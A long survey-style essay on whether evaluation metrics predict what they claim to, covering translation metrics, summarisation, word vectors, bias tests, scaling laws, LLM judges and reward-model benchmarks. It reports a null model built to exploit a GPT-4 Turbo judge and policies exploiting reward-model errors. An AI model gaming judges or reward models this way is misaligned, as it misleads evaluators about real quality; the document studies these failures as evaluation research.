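| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
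| Sentinel, source only | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can be right only on pairs that people also rated as ties. Its accuracy of 0.193 implies that about 19% of the pairs were ties. A metric can therefore no longer do well on the test for single translations by scoring only the source, as it could under pooling.

Lavie and colleagues report that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should. They did rank low overall, but on single translations the translation-only sentinel beat all 12 of the general-purpose language models the organisers prompted as judges, including GPT-4.1. This may be because fluency alone predicts the human scores fairly well. The scoring rule may also have put the language models at a disadvantage, because they tend to give round numbers and therefore many ties. The cut-off can turn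 small differences into ties, but it cannot break ties already in a judge's scores.

### Whether trained metrics still lead

In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues found that COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better 83.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BLEU. By the same measure in 2025, the figures were 70.1% for COMET22 and 76.7% for BLEU. The two results cover different languages and systems, so the trained metric's drop has several possible causes.

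Tuning is the best documented explanation. Some developers now train a translation system to raise COMET or a similar score, or generate many candidate translations and keep the one the metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems. When Lavie and colleagues kept only general language models and public translation services, COMET22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, while BLEU and chrF barely changed. Tuning can therefore explain COMET22's deficit against BLEU, but not the loss of its earlier lead.

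The translation-only sentinel had the largest rise, from 0.572 to 0.684, although nobody would choose it as a tuning target. It uses the same underlying network as COMET22 and was also trained on past contest ratings. Systems tuned on COMET may have learned to write text that such networks score highly regardless of the source. A team may therefore still be misled if it evaluates with a different metric that is closely related to the one it trained on.

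The organisers had also changed the test material, using longer passages, more languages, and source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate. People rated only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from one another, as measured by chrF. This selection spreads out the chrF scores, which may have helped chrF and similar metrics for the same reason that a wide range of systems raises a correlation.

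String-matching metrics also depend on a good reference. In five language pairs, people judged the human reference clearly better than every system, and in three others they ranked it in the middle of the systems or lower. BLEU's agreement with people was 0.15 lower in the second group, and COMET22's was 0.04 lower. Several language models that judge without a reference did better in the second group. The groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not fully explain these differences.

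In the contest's results, a BLEU difference of 0.87 points between two systems is usually statistically significant, but the difference must reach about 3 points before there is an 80% chance that people would also find a significant difference. A gain of one or two points can therefore be a real change in BLEU and still be too small for people to notice, which fits what Mathur and colleagues found in the 2019 data.

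None of these averages shows how well a metric detects complete failures. In 2025, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, or standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of flagged translations that were failures. In identifying the nearly worthless Serbian translations, a second human annotator had an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, and BLEU 18%.

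### The 2026 contest

The next contest changed both standards, the reference translations and the human scores. According to WMT (2026), it covered 21 language pairs, and its references were either machine translations corrected by people or synthetically generated, rather than written from scratch by translators. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the new scoring procedure, in which annotators rate several translations at once.

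*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, reprints part of the results. Over eight priority language pairs, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a prompted language model, had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924, compared with 0.890 for chrF, 0.862 for COMET22 and 0.822 for xCOMET XXL, a much larger trained metric. The contest also replaced its measure for single translations with a Pearson correlation of score differences, which was 0.736 for Gemini, 0.610 for COMET22 and 0.601 for chrF.

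Prompted language models therefore lead at both ranking systems and scoring single translations, after trailing badly on single translations a year earlier. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement. The new measure may also have contributed, because a correlation does not require a judge to reproduce ties exactly. The organisers changed the measure, the references, the rating procedure and the languages in the same year, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The claim that trained metrics beat string matching holds only in part. COMET22 was slightly better than chrF on single translations in 2026, but worse at ranking systems for the second year in a row.

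*Hy-MT3* also shows that a metric can be validated in one form and used in another. The team proposes TransRubric, which prompts a language model to list a translation's errors before scoring it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric averaged 0.832 over the two measures, against 0.830 for the contest entry that used the same model. To rank translation models, however, the team used two other judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, and mostly gave them a reference translation, which the validated version didn't use. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode came first among all the models tested. On a second metric with an unrelated judge, it came fourth, though less than a point behind the leader. The contest result is little evidence of whether a judge favours its own translations, because the judges that could have done so in the ranking weren't tested in the contest.

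The team also reports that TransRubric is more stable than people. The standard deviation was 3.3 points for repeated TransRubric scores of one translation and 15.6 for the scores of ten annotators. The first figure measures the program's consistency with itself, while the second measures disagreement between people. A program with a fixed bias would look perfectly stable by this test.

### Summaries by newer systems

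In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari and colleagues tested summarisation metrics on 25 recent systems instead of the entries to the 2008 and 2009 contests. Eleven copied sentences from the source article and 14 wrote their own. Annotators read the systems' summaries of 100 news articles and checked which facts from a reference summary each summary contained.

The ranking of metrics changed from one set of systems to another. The best metric on the 2008 contest was MoverScore, which compares summaries using a neural network's representations of words. On the 2009 contest it was JS-2, and on the newer systems it was the much older ROUGE-2. A developer who had switched to MoverScore based on the contest data would have ended up with a worse metric for the newer systems.

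The claim that ROUGE ranks an assorted set of summarisers roughly as people do held up better, but how closely the rankings agree depends on what people judge. In Deutsch, Dror and Roth's 2022 study, ROUGE's τ was higher on these 25 systems (0.73) than on another dataset, SummEval (0.45), which has 16 systems and, according to Gao and colleagues, rates four separate aspects of each summary. People judged the 25 systems by counting facts shared with a reference, which is close to what ROUGE does, so the higher figure may partly reflect this similarity. The two datasets also contain different systems, and 16 is a small sample.

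Deutsch and colleagues made two changes to the usual validation to match how researchers use the metric. First, they scored each system with ROUGE on the whole test set of more than 11,000 articles, instead of only the 100 that people had judged. Running ROUGE takes very little compute, and averaging over a hundred times as many articles cuts the random error in a system's score to about a tenth. This made the correlations more precise, although the human scores still came from 100 articles and the number of systems stayed the same.

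The second was restricting the comparison to pairs of systems within half a ROUGE point of each other, where τ fell to about zero. So neither dataset supports the claim researchers most needed, that a half-point gain means a better summary, though the test was too weak to rule it out.

Because human judgments are expensive, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tried to validate metrics without them. They prompted a language model to damage reference texts at six levels of severity, from harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They tested whether each metric's score fell as the damage rose, then compared the resulting ranking of metrics with the ranking from human judgments. For question answering in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings correlated at above 0.9 in several set-ups. For summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the language model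 and the prompt. For English-to-Czech translation, it was between 0.28 and 0.49.

Agreement was much higher for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, at 0.79 to 0.95, but Eigler and colleagues attribute part of this to a flaw in the standard ROUGE program, which discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE was therefore useless on Ukrainian text by either standard, and a few obviously bad metrics made the rankings agree. An outlying metric can inflate a correlation across metrics, just as an outlying model can inflate one across models. The study also ran each of its seven metrics with several settings to get more data points. Versions of the same metric are closely related, so the p-values overstate the evidence. Synthetic damage looks promising for question answering, but it cannot yet replace human judgment for summaries.

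### Word vectors and the tasks that use them

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed so that words found in similar contexts have similar lists. Before large language models, most language software started from such vectors, and researchers compared sets of them with word-similarity tests. In these tests, people rate how similar the words in each pair are, and the researcher calculates the cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors. The score is the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the ratings. This correlation is the metric, and validating it means testing whether sets of vectors with higher scores make the software built on them more accurate.

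*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) lists reasons to doubt word similarity tests. Raters disagree about what "similar" means, and many tests mix similarity (cup and mug) with relatedness (cup and coffee). One vector per word cannot represent a word with several meanings. Most tests had no separate set of word pairs for development, so researchers could tune their vectors on the same pairs they used to report results. Researchers also seldom tested whether the difference between two sets of vectors was statistically significant. The paper also cited earlier evidence that similarity scores correlate weakly with performance on downstream tasks.

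Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) tested whether word-similarity tests predict performance on downstream tasks in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*. They computed vectors from 3.8 billion words of text and varied the context window, the number of neighbouring words that count as a word's context. They scored each set of vectors on ten similarity tests and three labelling tasks (marking parts of speech, short phrases and names). Most of the similarity tests were poor predictors of performance on the labelling tasks. The exception was SimLex-999, whose raters were told to judge similarity and ignore relatedness.

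Widening the window raised most similarity scores but lowered accuracy on the tasks. A wide window groups words by topic, so "coffee" lands near "cup", which raises scores on tests that count relatedness. A narrow window groups words that play the same role in a sentence, and a program needs that grouping to mark nouns and verbs.

This is good evidence that most similarity tests are a bad guide to the choice of window for such tasks, though they may still be useful for other choices. The panel consisted of close variants that differed only in window size, which moves metric and outcome in opposite directions. More training text may well improve both, and the tests would then rank vectors trained on more text above those trained on less. The general claim that similarity predicts usefulness failed. There is some support for the narrower claim that a test of strict similarity is informative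 about grammatical tasks, but it rests on one exception among ten tests and a handful of vector sets.

### Bias in vectors and bias in applications

Word vectors also pick up social stereotypes. The standard measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female names. For each target word w, let s(w) be its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B. The bias score is

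[mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A score of zero means that neither set of targets lies closer to the male names. Researchers who developed ways to remove bias often reported a lower WEAT score as proof that their methods worked, assuming that applications built on the vectors would then treat people more equally.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word vectors more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by adjusting the vectors afterwards, and trained hundreds of models on them to decide whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech, in English and Spanish. They then measured the gap in each model's performance between groups of people. They found no relation between WEAT and this gap that held across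 tasks and languages.

The study included hundreds of models, but many shared the same vectors, and they covered only two tasks. Unlike in most validation studies, however, the researchers changed the bias themselves and observed the outcome. Someone who removes bias from vectors makes the same kind of change, so for that use the study is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models would have been.

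One objection is that the missing correlation could reflect a poor match between the tests, since associations between names and careers need not have anything to do with errors on hate speech about women. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) examined this in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, using 19 language models whose vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. They matched the kind of bias measured by the metric and the outcome, and corrected for noisy test data and differences in set-up. The two kinds of measure still did not reliably agree.

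Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Reducing a language model's bias before training it further on a task did little to reduce unequal treatment in that task. The data used in the later training accounted for more of the unequal treatment. If so, even a well-designed bias metric applied before that training misses much of what determines the outcome.

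Internal measures work better when taken after the model has learned its task. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov reduced bias during training on the task, then measured how easily a small classifier could recover gender from the model's internal representations. On two tasks, this measure tracked the reduction in application bias better than a version of WEAT did. It also revealed cases of superficial debiasing. These results support a narrower version of the original claim, that internal measures taken after task training can help researchers check whether a particular model's bias has fallen.

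## Training loss, benchmarks and automatic judges as predictors for language models

Bias measures taken before task training did not predict how the finished application would treat people. Developers of language models similarly rely on a score recorded during training to predict how well the model will later perform on tasks.

During pretraining, a language model processes large amounts of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

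Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. The most common scaling law is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from small models. A developer can use the formula to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. The forecast is useful only if a lower loss means better performance on tasks.

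### From probabilities to accuracy

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which a program can score from the model's probabilities. The program divides each listed answer's probability by the sum for all the listed answers and marks the question correct if the right answer has the largest share. The table shows an invented question with four answers.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
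|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Right answer's share | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Result | correct | wrong |

The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong, because one wrong answer gained even more probability.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much each step in turning log probabilities into right-or-wrong scores weakens the correlation with scale. They ran five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the score with training compute across the models and saved checkpoints of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the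 log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Converting log probabilities to probabilities leaves the ranks unchanged. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed answers cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Researchers had proposed continuous scores as a remedy for unpredictable accuracy, but one such score, the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the shares, did not restore the link. The link weakens when the calculation includes the probabilities of the wrong answers. As compute increased, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, those of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

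The question-by-question design makes accuracy look less predictable than it is for a whole benchmark. Accuracy on one question is either 0 or 1, so only an average over many questions can rise smoothly with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers do not average out, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. This nonlinearity does prevent anyone from calculating a benchmark's accuracy from average probabilities, but fluctuations that are independent from question to question still largely cancel in the average, and only those common to many questions remain.

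### How often loss predicts task performance

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed results for 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024, and checked whether performance on each task followed a simple curve as loss fell. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance rose suddenly, got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely or had no visible trend.

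The 39% figure excludes tasks with sudden or noisy improvement, even though performance on them could still have a high rank correlation with loss, so it is not the share of tasks on which lower loss goes with better performance. Gadre and colleagues had also acknowledged that single tasks can be hard to predict, and found clearer trends in averages over dozens of tasks. The reanalysis is stronger evidence against forecasting performance on a particular task from a curve than against using loss as a rough guide to general ability.

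The text used to measure the loss also matters. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large text collections. The RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when compared with C4 models that had the same loss on C4, but worse when the two groups were matched on their loss on computer code. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so training on it lowers the loss on code without necessarily improving CoQA scores.

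Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks across two sets of experiments. CommonsenseQA had an irregular trend in the first set and a smooth one in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in the first but none in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Because of this range restriction, the missing trend doesn't show that loss is uninformative about BoolQ performance.

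Later work has narrowed the claim. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. This finding is compatible with the irregular tasks, because models with equal losses can be equally accurate even if nobody knows in advance what accuracy a lower loss will bring. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two architectures trained on the same text, but not between two training texts.

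Forecasting a larger model's loss from small models requires careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not estimate a usable law. With 64 they could make out the law but not estimate it precisely, and with 256 their estimate was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so an untuned model can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to the design being tested. The researchers tested only forecasts of loss, and assumed that loss is linked to ability.

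Other researchers forecast accuracy without using the average loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict future accuracy from past accuracy and individual token losses, which an average hides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the loss with task-specific scores and tests forecasts up to about 18 times the compute of the last checkpoint used. These methods predict how one training recipe will improve with scale, so their success does not show that the same curve would rank models from different developers.

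### Training on the test task

Developers also differ in how much they prepare their models for benchmarks. Some include exam-style questions in the pretraining data, and others choose their data by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They consider the practice acceptable or at least unavoidable. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training data.

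They tested 56 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To separate preparation from scale, they fitted the regression

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is training compute and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to describe such preparation in their reports, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at equal compute. Its standard error treated each model family as a group, which allows for the dependence between siblings.

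The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point and were no longer significant, because the older models gained much more from the extra training.

After fine-tuning, models with larger training budgets still scored higher, so fine-tuning did not hide real differences by bringing every model to the same level. The regression explained 99% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' MMLU scores and 96% of the variation in their GSM8K scores.

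An experiment on the older models gives more direct evidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of these models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. Giving both groups the same further training reduced both leads to 0.6 points.

The question format explains much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU. MMLU normally lists four answers, and the model answers with a letter. The cloze format instead leaves the answers out of the question and compares the probabilities of their full text. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

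| Benchmark | Cloze format | Listed answers | Listed answers, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

On MMLU itself, switching to the cloze format reduced the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. Their advantage was mostly in answering questions in the usual format, and they did not necessarily know more.

Preparation can therefore distort the correlation between two benchmarks in either direction. If both are multiple choice, preparing for that format can raise both scores, which makes preparation a confounder and the benchmarks agree more. If a developer prepares for only one benchmark, preparation acts like noise and they agree less.

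### What agreement after equal training means

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models equal preparation for 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark's training data, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The original 61 came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they ranked the fine-tuned models by their scores on the test questions. The table shows the average Kendall's τ between rankings.

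| Rankings compared | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open and each other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity and each benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Without ties, a rise in Kendall's τ from 0.52 to 0.76 means that two benchmarks rank 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia, StackExchange and research papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training.

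The higher correlation applies to models after equal fine-tuning rather than as released. A company that will fine-tune a model on its own task wants to know which one will be best afterwards, and a ranking on one benchmark after equal training is good evidence for that. Someone who will use the model as released needs to know how it performs now, including any advantage its developer gained by preparing it. Equal fine-tuning removes that advantage from the comparison, but users still benefit from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a complement to ordinary testing, and call what it measures a model's potential.

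For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning was a good predictor of benchmark scores after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51. Such training tends to improve benchmark scores while worsening perplexity on ordinary text.

Scale probably accounts for much of the remaining agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After equal fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with training compute. So fine-tuning may have removed differences in preparation and left mainly differences in scale. Parameter count might have predicted the rankings nearly as well as the benchmarks did. The result does not show that a benchmark can pick the better of two similarly sized models.

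The choice of benchmarks may also have raised the agreement between rankings. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks after seeing anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. This was sensible, because giving models the same training does not make them equally prepared if the training does not work. But rankings on those six might well have agreed less, so the figure of 0.76 applies to benchmarks on which fine-tuning succeeds.

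Many newer benchmarks have no training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by adapting the models with reinforcement learning, which needs no separate training set. Rankings on three mathematics benchmarks became much more consistent, and a pair that already agreed still did. This supports the explanation based on preparation, though only for mathematics.

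### Automatic judges and human votes

Benchmarks with fixed answers cannot test how well a model handles open-ended requests, such as writing a letter. For these, developers often ask a strong language model to compare the model's answers with those of a reference model, and report how often the tested model wins. This win rate is usually validated by its correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

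AlpacaEval works this way with 805 instructions. Its judge favoured long answers, so its developers added a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that this raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for the improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). The 0.98 correlation is estimated fairly precisely, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 0.99 from the Spearman version of Fisher's formula.

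Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, advertise a 98.6% correlation with human preferences. For that figure, they adjusted both the judge's scores and the human votes for length and formatting, and used only votes on hard prompts. Against the ordinary English ranking, the correlation was 93%. Both figures come from the 20 models ranked highest on Chatbot Arena in April 2024 among those AlpacaEval had also tested.

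Later studies found lower correlations for length-controlled AlpacaEval on other panels.

| Study | Models | Correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* | 38 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Li and colleagues, ordinary votes | 20 | 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Li and colleagues, adjusted votes | 20 | 0.88 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| *Auto-Arena* | 7 (see below) | 0.82 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
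| *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* | 10 (see below) | 0.30 | −0.42 to 0.79 |

*Auto-Arena* (2024) reports a panel of nine models, but its Spearman correlation of 0.8214 is impossible with nine models unless there are ties. That value is possible with seven, so AlpacaEval scores were probably missing for two models. The same arithmetic suggests that *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) based its correlation on ten models.

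Small panels explain much of the disagreement but not all of it, because the intervals for 0.98 and 0.30 do not overlap. A narrower range of model quality in some panels could account for the rest, since the panel of 38 was the largest and the panel of 20 contained only highly ranked models. The human ranking also changes as people vote and new models are added. A developer can't assume that the 0.98 applies to the few models they are comparing.

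The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of benchmark. Across the same 20 models, Arena-Hard's correlation with the human ranking was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. The problem persisted in Han and Kim's 2026 test of five judges. A validation study applies only to the judge and set of prompts it tested, so a team that switches to a cheaper judge needs a new study.

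### Answers written for the judge

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model" that answers every instruction with the same irrelevant text, designed to exploit the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. People would give such answers no wins. The table compares the null model with the best verified entries at the time.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified entry |
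|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues did not need to see the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping these secret would not have prevented the attack.

The result shows that the published correlations do not extend to models built to score well with the judge. It does not refute those correlations, because they came from models built to answer the question. Suppose a judge ranks 20 ordinary models exactly as people do, and then a null model is added that the judge ranks first and people rank last. The null model's ranks differ by 20 and every other model's by 1, so Σd² is 420 and the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.73.

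Automatic judges' scores can also be inflated, to a lesser degree, without a deliberate attack. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Once they adjusted for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. The adjustment works against the stylistic changes they tried, but it can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure.

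### From benchmark scores to paid work

Employers care more about whether a model can do a job than about votes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this at Epoch AI in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They assessed the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% of the points.

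Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty relative to earlier models rather than to humans. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. Real tasks also require a model to gather context and use several tools.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a further test of six models. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its Capabilities Index. Leading the index is therefore not enough to qualify a model for these jobs, though the index could still rank models correctly for this work.

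A single index can also hide differences that matter to a company choosing a model. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that wanted a model to write code should have used the software engineering score, although gaps this small may not carry over to its own projects.

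It is still unclear whether the index predicts how models rank at paid work. Six models are too few to establish a relation unless it is very strong. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and models may rank differently in a law firm or a hospital.

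## Reward model benchmarks and the models trained with them

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect the answer's quality. Developers use these numbers to select a language model's answers or to train the language model further, so they care about the quality of the selected answers or of the trained model. Measuring the trained model's quality takes a full training run for each reward model. The usual metric, accuracy, takes much less compute. It is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people or another model marked as better. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, measures accuracy on about 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning.

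In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward score. This process does not change the language model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model. A reward model can label the pairs before training begins, but DPO does not use it during training.

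In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model being trained, called the policy, generates new answers throughout training. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in small steps, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model must therefore score answers from a policy that training has already changed, including any that exploit the reward model's errors.

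### Reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human ratings by letting reward models stand in for people. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as true quality, while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. This gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how accurately the substitute reproduced the golden model's preferences on RewardBench. They also optimised a policy with the substitute and calculated

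share of gain = (golden score with substitute − starting score) / (golden score with golden model − starting score)

where every score comes from the golden model. A share of 1 means that using the substitute cost nothing.

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's τ was 0.66 and 0.47, so if there were no ties, accuracy correctly ordered about 83% of the pairs of best-of-N results and 73% of the pairs of PPO results. Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which understates it, but their scatter plots show policies with very different results at nearly the same accuracy. For PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate substitute had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, close to the 0.50 that a policy would score if it always came second out of nine.

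The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent pairs would. These models differ only in how many labels the researchers reversed. Public reward models also differ in base model, training data and systematic biases, so accuracy may predict less about them.

Wen and colleagues compared their results with a simple theory in which a reward score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let q be the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. They solved the relation between q and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

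accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√q)/π

When a reward model scores an answer above the mean, the answer's true quality is on average above the mean by only a fraction of that amount. The fraction is 0.5 for a reward model with 75% accuracy, so half of any gain in its score would be a real gain in quality. About a fifth would be real at 65% accuracy, and about nine tenths at 90%.

If the noise were independent, stronger selection would always improve true quality, though by less than the increase in score. This is roughly what happened in one of the experiments. With another golden model, stronger selection eventually lowered true quality for nearly every substitute, although the accuracies were similar. Errors concentrated in particular kinds of answer could cause such a decline, because selection favours those answers. Accuracy measures how often a reward model errs on ordinary pairs, but doesn't show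 which kinds of answer the errors affect.

The correlation also depends on the test data. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the overall correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 with most ways of scoring agreement.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

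*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used real people's votes as the outcome. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training with a reward model.) The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. It also contains answers to 2,555 prompts, such as mathematics problems, from five existing benchmarks where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

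"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" validated its benchmark, PPE, by using nine reward models to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model ranked the answers, and its top-ranked answer was paired with another from a randomly chosen rank. DPO then trained a copy of Llama to prefer the top-ranked answers. Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained models and three unmodified models over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes.

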